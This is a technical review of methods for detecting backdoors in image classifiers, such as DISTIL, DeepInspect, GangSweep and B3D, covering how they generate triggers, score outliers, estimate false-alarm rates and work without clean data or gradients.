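Different starting noise gives different candidates, and the scan involves no training that could collapse them onto a single trigger, as may happen with DeepInspect. But DISTIL makes little use of this variety, because it stops at the first candidate that passes for each pair of classes and so returns only one trigger per pair.

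DISTIL then adds that trigger unchanged to every source image it tests. It can still flag models with sample-specific backdoors, and it judged 91.3% of the traffic-sign models correctly in the test on input-aware triggers where Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing. DISTIL can't be reproducing the attacker's triggers in these models, because a trigger made for one image rarely works on another. Mirzaei and colleagues hypothesize that even sophisticated backdoors leave the model with some fixed pattern that works across images.

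Their repair experiment offers some support. They took a CIFAR-10 model with an input-aware backdoor and retrained it on correctly labeled images carrying DISTIL's triggers. The attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 7.4%, compared with 38.4% when they used Neural Cleanse's triggers. Unlearning the fixed patterns seems to have also damaged the planted backdoor, so the two probably have something in common. Mirzaei and colleagues don't report retraining on clean images alone, which would have made it easier to say how much.

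### Fewer pairs of classes

A model with *K* classes has *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs of source and target classes, and each pair needs at least one full run of the diffusion model. That is 1,806 pairs for the 43 traffic sign classes and 16,770 for a model with 130 classes. Fast DISTIL tests only one source class for each target class, which reduces these numbers to 43 and 130.

To choose the source class, it computes φ(*y*), the average output of the network's second-to-last layer for images of class *y*, and picks

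source = the class *y* with the lowest cosine similarity between φ(*y*) and φ(target)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so this is the class that the network represents as least like the target. Mirzaei and colleagues reason that a pattern that can move images that far must rely on an especially strong shortcut. On the Round 11 models, the change cut the average scan time from 14.4 hours to 0.2 hours.

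The DISTIL paper says that Fast DISTIL doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but its own table shows a loss of between 2.3 and 5.6 points in every round. Perhaps trying more pairs helps mainly because it gives DISTIL more chances to find a good candidate. Backdoors that work only on certain source classes could also explain the loss, since a scan that starts from yield signs could miss a trigger that turns only stop signs into speed limit signs. But the results don't fit this explanation well. Round 4, where each trigger works on a single source class, has the smallest loss, and Round 0 has one of the largest, although its five classes leave only four possible sources for each target.

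### Object detectors

An object detector finds several objects in one picture and outputs a box and a label for each. Mirzaei and colleagues adapt DISTIL by adding a second gradient to the formula:

∇ log *P*(box → corner | *x*ₜ)

Here *P* is the probability that the centre of each predicted box falls in a randomly chosen corner of the picture. The candidate trigger should therefore make the detector relabel a stop sign and draw its box in the wrong place. The detector's score is the shift in its class predictions plus the average distance the boxes move.

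The corner term rewards displacement of the detector's boxes, but the attacker's backdoor may only change labels. In that case, the extra gradient could pull the search away from the trigger. DISTIL judged 63.7% of TrojAI's object detectors correctly, which beat the other scanners in the test but is far below its results on classifiers. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) introduces a more recent scanner for detectors, which looks for shifts in the predictions a detector makes before it removes duplicate boxes.

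### Pretrained generators that help people find triggers

DISTIL doesn't yet seem to have a direct successor among scanners for image classifiers. The most similar methods are slightly older and produce pictures for people to interpret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. The entrants knew that the ImageNet classifier they worked on was backdoored, so their task was to work out what the triggers looked like.

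FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) uses its diffusion model only after finding a rough trigger by gradient descent. Extra loss terms make this trigger smoother, increase its contrast, and keep it from resembling the target class. CLIP then captions the trigger, and the diffusion model redraws it from the image and caption. Because the diffusion model runs after the search, it can't steer the search away from adversarial noise. It can only make the result easier to recognize, and it might turn a meaningless pattern into a convincing object. Reese and colleagues accordingly discuss FEUD under interpretability, apart from their chapter on detection by trigger inversion.

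RFLA-Gen2 fine-tunes BigGAN, a large pretrained GAN, to produce patches that send images to the target class when pasted onto them. DISTIL avoids such training against the suspect model. Like FEUD, RFLA-Gen2 penalizes patches that look like the target class. DISTIL has no such penalty, although it too could draw the target class instead of a trigger. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the backdoored model with a benign one to see which classes the backdoor has made it confuse, but a defender with a single suspect model would have no benign version to compare.

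The classifier had four secret triggers, each an everyday object. RFLA-Gen2's team identified all of them: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. FEUD's team identified three but mistook the carrot for a basket. For twelve other triggers, people looked at a method's pictures and tried to pick the right description from eight options. RFLA-Gen2 beat the previous record of 49%. Across all the methods, patch and object triggers could be found, but triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as by giving it a wood-grain texture, were mostly not found. Casper and colleagues suggest that these style triggers may be too hard for people to recognize, which would not necessarily stop an automatic scanner.

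## Turning generated triggers into a verdict

A flexible generator can find working triggers for clean classes too, so a scanner has to summarize each class's triggers in a statistic and decide when that statistic is abnormal. DeepInspect uses the size of the triggers, GangSweep mainly uses the classifier's response to them, and MESA and DISTIL use how well they work.

### Size: distance from the median

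DeepInspect and the U-Net scanner both build on the outlier test that Wang and colleagues chose for Neural Cleanse. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far a typical class lies from the median class. Suppose the triggers for ten classes have L1 norms of 12, 58, 59, 61, 62, 63, 64, 66, 68 and 70. The test works like this:

1. Find the median norm, which is 62.5.
2. Compute each class's distance from it: 50.5, 4.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5.
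3. Take the median of these distances. This is the MAD, here 3.5.
4. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which gives 5.19. For normally distributed data, the product estimates the standard deviation.
5. Divide each distance by the product to get the anomaly index. The first class scores 50.5 / 5.19 = 9.7, and no other class scores above 1.5.

The test flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger's norm is below the median, since an unusually large trigger is not suspicious.

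The standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. The ten norms have a mean of 58.3 and a standard deviation of 16.7, which puts the first class only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean. Even a far more extreme norm would barely increase that distance, because no value in a set of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

### DeepInspect's left-tail version

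Trigger norms cannot fall below zero but can be arbitrarily large, so their distribution is often lopsided. The double MAD test allows for this by measuring spread separately below and above the median. Under the usual rule, given in Real Statistics' *Double MAD*, a value is a potential outlier if it lies too far from the median relative to the spread on its own side. Chen and colleagues use a variant based only on the lower side and call the resulting index the deviation factor.

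In the example with one infected class, using the left-tail MAD makes no difference. The five lowest classes lie 50.5, 4.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5 from the median, so the left-tail MAD is still 3.5 and the first class still scores 9.7.

Now suppose three classes are infected, and the norms are 12, 14, 16, 61, 62, 63, 64, 66, 68 and 70. The median is still 62.5. The ordinary MAD rises only to 4.5, so the infected classes score between 7.0 and 7.6 and the ordinary test flags all three. But three of the five classes below the median are now infected, so the left-tail MAD is 46.5. The smallest trigger scores only 50.5 / (1.4826 × 46.5) = 0.73, so the left-tail test flags none of them.

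It is unclear whether DeepInspect has this weakness, because its description fits several formulas. Chen and colleagues measure the distances of the lower classes from "the group median", which could be the median of all classes or only of the lower ones. If it is the median of the lower ones, it equals 16 in the example, and the test flags the clean classes with norms of 61 and 62 instead of the infected ones. Chen and colleagues then multiply a "population deviation" by 1.4826. If this deviation is the ordinary MAD over all classes, the test flags all three infected classes.

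Their results don't settle the matter. They detected backdoors in a digit classifier with five target classes out of ten, but if the five triggers were about equally small, neither the ordinary MAD nor the usual left-tail version would flag any of them. Either the triggers differed a lot in size or the formula was different.

The verdict can also depend on τ, the size threshold the defender chose, because they compare the hinge loss from training, max(0, norm − τ), rather than the norm itself. If every norm is above τ, subtracting τ from all of them doesn't change the scores. But if τ is 60 in the example with one infected class, the three smallest norms, 12, 58 and 59, all become 0. The infected class then scores 0.67 and no longer stands out from the clean ones.

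The table gives the deviation factors of the five backdoored models before and after retraining each one on correctly labelled images carrying the generator's triggers. The last column gives the success rate of the attacker's own trigger after retraining.

| Model | Classes | Deviation factor before repair | After repair | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3.59 | 1.56 | 7.4% |
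| GTSRB | 43 | 3.15 | 1.42 | 8.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 3.82 | 1.67 | 9.4% |
| VGGFace, square | 2,622 | 6.91 | 1.79 | 9.7% |
| VGGFace, watermark | 2,622 | 6.68 | 1.82 | 8.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the repaired models are safe to deploy because they score below 2. But the trigger still works on 9.4% of images for ResNet-18, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The repair also trained the models to ignore the kind of trigger that DeepInspect generates, so a second DeepInspect scan is a weak check on the repair.

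### Behaviour: how the classifier reacts

GangSweep's masks differ from image to image. Zhu and colleagues judge each candidate target class by how its masks affect the classifier, using three statistics.

The first is persistence, the success rate of masks on other images of the same source class. A class is suspicious only if its persistence exceeds 90%.

The other two statistics use the logits φ(*x*), the classifier's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. With *x′* for the image plus its own mask, they are

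shift distance: *D* = max φ(*x′*) − max φ(*x*)

shift variance: *V* = var(φ(*x′*) − φ(*x*))

Suppose the highest logit for a clean stop sign is 12. If the mask activates a backdoor, the classifier may misclassify the sign with high confidence and give the target class a logit of 25, so *D* is 13. For a clean class, GangSweep's loss stops rewarding a higher target score once the target is ahead, so the mask may leave an ambiguous picture whose highest logit is 5, which makes *D* −7. In the clean traffic-sign model that Zhu and colleagues plot, all the distances are negative.

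Shift variance should be low for a backdoored class, because similar masks change the logits in similar ways. The formula omits what the variance is taken over, but this reasoning only makes sense if the variance is over images.

Zhu and colleagues convert *V* and *D* into signed scores by subtracting the median over classes and dividing by 1.4826 times the MAD. They then average the two:

anomaly index = (*Z*_V + *Z*_D) / 2

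The cutoff is again 2. As written, the formula can miss a backdoored class, because such a class should have a large positive *Z*_D and a negative *Z*_V, which partly cancel when averaged. For example, scores of 6 and −3 average to 1.5, so the class would pass. Reversing the sign of *Z*_V raises the average to 4.5. The implementation presumably does this, although it isn't mentioned in the paper.

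### Does combining the statistics help?

Zhu and colleagues compared the statistics on three backdoored models. The table shows the classes each statistic flagged, with the anomaly index where there is one.

| Model | Triggers | True target | Persistence | Shift distance | Shift variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 7 (8.10) | none (1.37) | 1 (4.39) |
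| GTSRB | 2 | 37 | 37 | 37 (7.47) | 38 (2.09) | 37 (3.63) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 4 (4.37) | none (1.48) | 4 (2.27) |

None of the individual statistics is correct in every case, but the combined index is. Persistence flags three clean CIFAR-10 classes, so masks that work across images exist for these classes too. Shift variance never identifies the target class, and it flags the wrong class on the traffic signs.

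Shift variance contributes little to the combined index, though. On GTSRB, class 37 has a distance score of 7.47 and a combined index of 3.63. If the index is a plain average, the variance score is 2 × 3.63 − 7.47 = −0.21. The same calculation for class 4 on CIFAR-10 gives 0.17. Both are practically zero, so the target class had ordinary variance in both models, and averaging roughly halved the distance score. On CIFAR-10, this brought a clear detection close to the cutoff. The two values are also too small to show which sign convention the implementation uses.

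On ImageNet the combination did remove a false flag on class 7, but that class had already failed the persistence test. Requiring a class to pass both persistence and shift distance would have given the right answer for all three models without using shift variance. Three models are too few to show which rule is better in general.

### Strength: how well the triggers work

MESA uses a simpler rule. Qiao and colleagues train a generator for each class and flag any class whose triggers succeed more often than a threshold the defender sets. Across their 51 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the average success rate was always above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for every other class, so any threshold between those values would have separated the true target from the other classes in every model.

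The gap is so wide because MESA fixes the trigger size in advance. Its generators could only produce 3 × 3 patches, which are apparently too small to send most images to a clean class. The gap may disappear if a defender allows larger triggers. In a clean ImageNet network, Tao and colleagues found a natural patch that worked on most images and covered about the same share of the picture as a 3 × 3 patch does on CIFAR-10. A scanner that searched for patches of that size with a 50% threshold would have reported a backdoor in that network.

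The 51 models are also similar to each other, because Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned all of them from the same clean network and gave them the same target class. The results for the other nine classes are therefore mainly evidence about that network, and they provide little evidence of how often MESA would flag a class in a different one.

DISTIL also measures strength, but for pairs of classes. Mirzaei and colleagues add the finished trigger δ to held-out images of the source class and compute

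score(δ) = average over *x* of [*p*(target | *x* + δ) − *p*(source | *x* + δ)]

where *p* is the suspect classifier's probability. The score of the whole model is the highest score over all pairs, and the target class of that pair is the one they name as the attacker's.

If the classifier gives stop signs with the trigger an average probability of 20% for "stop sign" and 70% for "speed limit", the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A trigger that does nothing scores close to −1, because the classifier still recognizes the stop signs. A trigger that makes the classifier choose some third class scores about 0. Only a clearly positive score shows that the trigger shifts predictions to the target class.

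DISTIL identifies the target class less reliably than it detects a backdoor. On traffic-sign models with a single target class, it identified the right class for 65% to 85% of them, depending on the attack. For input-aware attacks, it identified the target only 70% of the time, although its verdicts scored 91.3%. A scan can apparently reach the right verdict from a pattern unrelated to the attacker's target, such as a natural weakness of another class.

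### How many false alarms to expect

Wang and colleagues write that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. Chen and colleagues describe the same cutoff as a significance level of 0.05. Both figures apply to a single normally distributed value that can deviate in either direction. The scanners flag only unusually small triggers, which halves the false-alarm rate for each class to about 2.3%, but they test every class, so the chance of at least one false alarm per model is higher.

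If the norms of clean classes are normally distributed and independent of each other, the chance that a clean model with *K* classes gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^*K*

The probability of at least one false alarm is about 21% for 10 classes and 63% for 43. With 1,000 classes, a false alarm is practically certain, and the expected number of flagged classes is 23.

Suppose a carmaker scans 100 traffic-sign models, of which 10 are backdoored, and the scanner catches all 10. At a false-alarm rate of 63%, it also flags about 57 of the 90 clean ones. Only about 15% of the flagged models would then have a backdoor, not 95%.

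The published results look much better than this. Chen and colleagues found no false positives, even on models with 1,000 and 2,622 classes. Among 1,000 normally distributed norms, the smallest should lie about 3.2 standard deviations below the median, yet their clean ResNet-18 model scored below 2. The norms of clean classes must therefore have a much shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. DeepInspect's loss could cause this, since it stops rewarding further shrinking once a trigger reaches the threshold τ.

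Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 classes in the face model with 1,283 classes, close to the 29 that the normal distribution predicts. In a backdoored model with 2,622 classes, it wrongly flagged only one, although the prediction is 60. So the real false-alarm rate varies between models and can be far lower than predicted, and the cutoff of 2 doesn't guarantee any particular rate.

With few classes, the real rate could also be higher than calculated. The MAD of ten norms is a rough estimate, and a left-tail version uses only five. When the estimate is too small, ordinary classes look extreme.

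A defender can account for the number of classes by raising the cutoff. Under the same assumptions, a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole model requires a cutoff of 2.57 with 10 classes, 3.04 with 43, 3.88 with 1,000 and 4.11 with 2,622. Four of DeepInspect's five backdoored models would still exceed their cutoffs, though the GTSRB model, which scores 3.15, would do so only narrowly. ResNet-18, which scores 3.82, would narrowly pass as clean.

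GangSweep averages two scores, which makes it stricter than a single score with the same cutoff. If the two scores are independent and normal, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.71, so a cutoff of 2 flags just 0.23% of clean classes. The false-alarm rate per model is then about 2% for 10 classes and 10% for 43, even before the persistence test. Zhu and colleagues report that their clean models for four datasets, three with 10 classes and one with 43, all scored below 2. Under those assumptions, all four would score below 2 about 84% of the time, compared with 19% for a single score. Zero false positives is therefore a plausible result for GangSweep, but weak evidence that its true false-positive rate is close to zero.

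### Few classes and many targets

An outlier test needs enough clean classes to show what is normal. With two classes, the MAD test can never flag either one. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both are equally far from it and score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, even if one norm is 12 and the other is 70.

With three classes, the result depends only on the gaps between the median norm and the other two. If the norms are 58, 62 and 63, the MAD is 1 and the first class scores 4 / 1.4826 = 2.7, so the test flags it even though all three norms are similar.

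The opposite problem arises when the attacker infects many classes. In principle, the ordinary MAD can tolerate infections in just under half of them, but Wang and colleagues found that the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoors. The limit was 3 of 10 classes for handwritten digits and 375 of 1,283 for one of the face models.

An attacker who knows about the outlier test can avoid it by infecting more classes. The test assumes that attackers will infect only a few to stay hidden, but in the experiments a traffic-sign network could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy. Only the outlier test failed on these models. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, and those triggers were all smaller than the ones for clean classes.

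Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, avoid comparing classes altogether. They take an image and find the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it, then check whether the same change works on another image of the same class. Their statistic, expected transferability (ET), is the probability that it does. For two random images there are three possibilities. Each image's change works on the other, neither does, or only one of them does. If the first two have probabilities *P*_both and *P*_neither, then

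ET = ½ + ½ · (*P*_both − *P*_neither)

The formula holds because, when only one change in a pair transfers, it is equally likely to be either image's. If changes transfer both ways in 10% of pairs and neither way in 60%, ET is 0.25. If a backdoor raises the first figure to 80% and lowers the second to 5%, ET is 0.875.

Xiang and colleagues therefore suspect a backdoor whenever ET exceeds ½. They argue that in a clean model the smallest change for one image usually fails on another, so *P*_neither should exceed ½. With a planted trigger, the same small change works on both. Since the threshold is the same for every class, the rule works for two classes and any number of targets.

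This is close to GangSweep's persistence, but GangSweep could not adopt the threshold of ½ because its generator uses the same weights for all images, which encourages masks that work across images. Xiang and colleagues instead solve a separate problem for each image. Three clean CIFAR-10 classes exceeded even GangSweep's 90% threshold. ET could also misclassify a class, since a strong natural weakness could push a clean class above ½, and a trigger that works only on its own image could leave an infected class below it.

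Strength scores don't need infected classes to be rare either. Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger sends each class to a different target. Its scores ranged from 81.3% to 90.8% across attacks and averaged 86.5%, compared with an average of 88.5% on BackdoorBench, where most attacks have a single target. An all-to-all attack, however, has no single target class for DISTIL to identify.

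### Thresholds that depend on known models

Scores that don't compare classes need a separate threshold, which is usually set by scanning a set of clean models and choosing a value that few of them exceed. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defender often has no clean models for the same task and cannot train any. A defender with enough data and computing power to train several clean traffic-sign classifiers would have little need to download one from an untrusted source.

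The pseudocode in the supplement to Mirzaei and colleagues' DISTIL paper counts a model as backdoored if its highest score reaches λ₂. The main paper uses λ₂ for a different quantity, the probability that a finished image needs to become a candidate trigger, such as 0.95. Neither the paper nor the supplement gives a separate value for the verdict.

If the reported percentages are AUROC, they don't depend on a chosen threshold, so they don't show how often a defender with one model and one fixed threshold would be right. If they are accuracies, the threshold matters, and Mirzaei and colleagues had TrojAI's labelled training models to tune it on. They had to add 100 clean models to the other benchmark, BackdoorBench, because it included only one clean model per architecture.

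A single threshold is also unlikely to suit every number of classes, because DISTIL takes the maximum over all pairs. If each pair of clean classes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the other pairs, the false-alarm rate is 2% for a clean model with 5 classes (20 pairs) and 84% for one with 43 classes (1,806 pairs). Fast DISTIL, with only 43 pairs for the larger model, would have a rate of about 4%.

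### How little of the distribution reaches the verdict

These methods can all generate many triggers, but their verdicts make little use of how those triggers vary. DeepInspect compares one trigger size per class. The U-Net scanner averages the size of the changes over images. MESA trains its generators to produce varied triggers but then averages the triggers' success rates. A generator with a thousand different triggers therefore gets the same score as one that repeats a single trigger, if both succeed 95% of the time. DISTIL keeps one trigger per pair of classes, then keeps only the highest score.

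GangSweep's persistence reflects variation indirectly, since masks that look alike are more likely to work on each other's images. Of the three statistics, only shift variance measures spread directly, and it measures the spread of the masks' effects rather than of the masks themselves. It was also the least useful of the three in Zhu and colleagues' comparison.

A more direct test might compare the size of the region of working triggers across classes. A class with a planted backdoor should have many more working patches of a given size than a clean class. The second term of MESA's loss already estimates something related, but Qiao and colleagues use that estimate only to train the generator, not to decide which class is infected.

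## Scanning without clean data or gradients

A defender may lack clean images, access to gradients, or both. A carmaker that downloads a traffic-sign classifier can compute gradients from its weights but may have no photographs for the task. A bank that uses a face-recognition service over the internet may have plenty of photographs, but it can only submit them and read the answers. A scanner may need clean images to generate triggers, to score the triggers, or for both.

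### What each scanner needs

The table covers the scanners described so far and four methods that use only the model's outputs. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces B3D and B3D-SS, a version that uses synthetic images. The others are *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021), *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) and the adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues.

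| Scanner | Access to the model | Images for generating triggers | Images for scoring triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | Clean images | None, uses trigger size |
| DeepInspect | Gradients, despite its black-box label | None, reconstructs its own | None, uses trigger size |
| MESA | Gradients | Clean images | Clean images |
| GangSweep | Gradients | Clean images | Clean images |
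| U-Net scanner | Gradients | Clean images | Clean images |
| DISTIL | Gradients | None | Clean images of the source class |
| B3D | Class probabilities | Clean images | None, uses trigger size |
| B3D-SS | Class probabilities | None, makes its own | None, uses trigger size |
| AEVA | Predicted label only | 40 clean images per class | None beyond those |
| DeBackdoor | Class probabilities | 32 clean images | The same images |
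| Adaptive method | Class scores | None, tries a fixed list | 10 or 20 clean images per class |

Only B3D-SS needs neither clean images nor gradients, and it doesn't train a generator.

DISTIL generates triggers without data, but it needs held-out images of the source class to score them. Fast DISTIL also needs images of each class to choose its source classes.

### Reconstructing images from the classifier

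DeepInspect replaces clean data with model inversion, which uses a classifier to reconstruct images of its classes. For a class *t*, it searches for an image *x* that minimizes

*c*(*x*) = 1 − *f*(*x*; *t*) + AuxInfo(*x*)

where *f*(*x*; *t*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to *t*. AuxInfo is an optional term for prior knowledge about the images, for example that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The search can start from a blank or random image and change the pixels a little at a time by gradient descent. If the classifier at first gives "stop sign" a probability of 2%, the first part of the objective is 0.98. Once the probability reaches 99%, it is 0.01.

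This objective gives little guidance at the start. The size of its slope with respect to the classifier's raw score for *t* is *f*(1 − *f*). With 1,000 classes, *f* typically starts at about 0.001, so the slope is also about 0.001. At the same point, the slope of the cross-entropy, −log *f*, which Dong and colleagues use to make their synthetic images, is about 1 in size.

Any image that the classifier confidently labels "stop sign" satisfies the first term, even if it doesn't look like a stop sign to a person. Without a strong prior, the images may therefore look more like textured noise than photographs. Chen and colleagues don't say which prior they used, if any.

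Substitute images can bias a comparison of trigger sizes. If the classifier labels most of them as speed limit signs, a tiny trigger is enough to send nearly all of them to that class, which then looks infected even if it is clean. Dong and colleagues therefore make the same number of synthetic images for every class, and DeepInspect's reconstructions also cover all classes.

The backdoor itself could also affect the reconstructions. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) started from random noise and changed it to excite a backdoored network's neurons as strongly as possible, and the planted trigger appeared in the result. Inverting the target class might also produce the trigger, since adding the trigger is an easy way to raise that class's score.

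A trigger in the reconstructed images of the target class shouldn't hide the backdoor from DeepInspect, because the reconstructions of other classes would not contain it. But it could interfere with repair, because DeepInspect fine-tunes the model partly on its reconstructed images, and an image that contains the trigger and is labeled as the target class would reinforce the backdoor. That may be one reason the attacker's trigger still worked 7.4% to 9.7% of the time after repair, compared with about 3% when Chen and colleagues used clean data.

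Chen and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on reconstructed images of traffic signs, and it missed white squares of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels. In its original tests, Neural Cleanse had used clean images and detected squares of up to 14 × 14, so the reconstructions may have caused the failures at 2 × 2 and 12 × 12. DeepInspect detected all the squares, but the two methods performed comparably when both had clean data.

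### How few clean images are enough?

It may be easier to collect a few clean images than to reconstruct them. The data-limited detector in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* needs only one image per class, so a carmaker can photograph one example of each of 43 traffic signs. This white-box detector finds one change that works across images and a separate change for each image, then compares the features they produce in the network's second-to-last layer. For the target class, both kinds of change should exploit the planted shortcut and produce similar features. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the detector classified between 98.3% and 100% of CIFAR-10 models correctly, depending on the attack.

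The same researchers built a detector that needs no clean images, and they report an average AUROC of 0.99 for both versions. But the data-free version did far worse in a comparison by Popovic and colleagues, who took most of their figures from an earlier paper. It detected none of the CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers and 23% of the GTSRB ones.

Scanners can also use images from outside the model's task. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses about 1,000 unlabelled images of this kind to search for triggers in customized versions of CLIP, but it still needs white-box access.

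### Is DeepInspect a black-box method?

Chen and colleagues assume that the defender knows only the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores for any image the defender submits. They argue that DeepInspect is black-box because recovering triggers requires no information about the model's internals, and they suggest offering it as a service that needs only API access.

The training procedure doesn't fit that description. Let *w* be the generator's weights and *x′* = *x* + *G*(*z*, *t*) the altered image. For the part of the loss that depends on the classifier, the chain rule gives

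∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*L*/∂*x′*) · (∂*G*/∂*w*)

The defender can compute the second factor because they control the generator. The first factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input. Someone with the weights can compute it by backpropagation, but an API that returns only scores doesn't provide it. If the API returns a 12% probability that a stop sign with a candidate trigger is a speed limit sign, the defender still doesn't know which pixels to change to raise that probability. Model inversion, which Chen and colleagues also describe as gradient descent, has the same problem.

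Later papers disagree about whether DeepInspect is a black-box defence. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* lists it as a black-box defence with unlimited queries and puts GangSweep in the same category, although GangSweep also trains its generators through the classifier. Zhang and colleagues call DeepInspect black-box too. Dong and colleagues say that DeepInspect's "black-box" setting means only that no clean dataset is available, and that the method still needs the model's gradients. Guo and colleagues agree that it isn't strictly black-box.

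This disagreement also explains why Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect the first black-box detector, while Dong and colleagues say the same of B3D on a conference poster. If black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs, DeepInspect as described does not qualify.

### What it would cost to estimate the gradient

A defender could make DeepInspect black-box by estimating the missing gradient from queries. The usual method adds random noise to the input and observes how the loss changes:

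∂*L*/∂*x′* ≈ average over *j* of *L*(*x′* + σε_*j*) · ε_*j* / σ

Each ε_*j* is an array of random numbers, σ sets how far each test moves from the current image, and *j* runs from 1 to *k*. Directions that raise the loss get more weight than directions that lower it, so their weighted average tends to point toward higher loss. Subtracting the average loss from each loss value makes the estimate less noisy, because otherwise even a direction that doesn't change the loss gets a large weight.

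Each gradient estimate takes *k* queries per image. B3D uses 50 samples per estimate and AEVA uses 200. If DeepInspect's generator needed 10,000 training steps with 32 images each, it would take 16 million queries with 50 samples per estimate and 64 million with 200. At 1,000 queries per second, the scan would take about 4 to 18 hours.

Model inversion could require many more queries. Reconstructing five images for each of 2,622 faces requires 13,110 searches. If each search took 500 steps with 50 queries per step, this stage alone would need about 328 million queries.

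These estimates would also be inaccurate. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient is about √(*k*/(*k* + *d*)), where *k* is the number of samples and *d* is the number of pixel values. With 50 samples, that is 0.13 for a traffic-sign image and 0.02 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The errors partly cancel over many steps, but training would probably need more steps than with exact gradients.

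DeepInspect's auto-encoder could help with large images. The defender owns the decoder, so they could estimate the gradient with respect to its short input vector instead of the pixels. If the vector had 100 numbers, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients would rise to about 0.58. Chen and colleagues don't report trying this.

### B3D: learning where to search

B3D minimizes the same loss as Neural Cleanse, but instead of adjusting one mask and one pattern directly, it learns the parameters of a probability distribution over them. For every pixel,

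*m* ~ Bernoulli(*g*(θ_m)) and *p* = *g*(*p′*), with *p′* ~ Normal(θ_p, σ²)

where *g*(*u*) = ½(tanh *u* + 1) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part is a biased coin toss that decides whether the trigger covers the pixel, and the second draws its colour. Sampled masks therefore contain only zeros and ones, like the attacker's white square.

Let *F*(*m*, *p*) be the loss for a sampled trigger. B3D looks for the θ_m and θ_p that give the lowest average loss, and estimates the two gradients separately:

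gradient for θ_m ≈ average over *j* of *F*(*m*_*j*, *g*(θ_p)) · 2(*m*_*j* − *g*(θ_m))

gradient for θ_p ≈ average over *j* of *F*(*g*(θ_m), *g*(θ_p + σε_*j*)) · ε_*j* / σ

Suppose the trigger currently covers a certain corner pixel with a probability of 0.3. Of ten sampled masks, three cover the pixel and have a loss of 2, while seven leave it alone and have a loss of 5. The first estimate is then

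[3 × 2 × 2 × 0.7 + 7 × 5 × 2 × (−0.3)] / 10 = −1.26.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so θ_m increases and later masks cover the pixel more often. The defender needs only the loss values, which they can compute from the class probabilities.

Each step tests 50 masks and 50 patterns on a batch of images. Dong and colleagues run the search until it converges and don't report a total number of queries. With batches of 32 images and 1,000 steps, the search would take 3.2 million queries per class, or about 138 million for the 43 traffic-sign classes. Dong and colleagues found similar results with 20 to 100 samples, so a defender might be able to cut the queries by more than half by using 20 samples instead of 50.

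B3D-SS needs no clean photographs. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it starts from random images and uses the same kind of gradient estimate to adjust them until the classifier assigns 100 of them to each class. This didn't work for the much larger ImageNet pictures, so Dong and colleagues used pictures from BigGAN instead. This is a favourable case, because the public BigGAN models were trained on ImageNet itself. A defender scanning a medical classifier may not find a generator trained on similar images.

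The table gives the percentage of models each method judged correctly. Dong and colleagues tested about 200 models per dataset, roughly a quarter of them clean. The ImageNet models had only ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| B3D | 97.5% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| B3D-SS | 97.5% | 100.0% | 95.5% |

Working without gradients apparently did not hurt detection in these tests. On CIFAR-10, B3D wrongly flagged 2 of the 50 clean models, compared with 8 for Neural Cleanse. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the masks. Neural Cleanse can spread a faint mask over a large area and still get a small norm, while B3D must either cover a pixel fully or leave it unchanged.

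Despite its perfect score on traffic signs, B3D flagged clean classes along with the true target in 58 of the 129 backdoored models. The test also used only static patches of at most 3 × 3 pixels as triggers.

Without the weights, a defender can't retrain the model after finding a backdoor. Dong and colleagues instead filter its inputs by adding the recovered trigger to each incoming image and comparing the predictions before and after. The prediction for a clean image should change completely, but an image that already carries the attacker's trigger should stay in the target class. This comparison separated clean images from triggered ones with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00.

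### A search distribution is not a trigger distribution

MESA's distribution is meant to cover all working triggers, whereas B3D samples triggers from its distribution only to estimate which way to move the search. B3D's loss doesn't reward variety, and its coin-toss probabilities tend towards 0 or 1 as the search converges, so the search returns a single mask and pattern.

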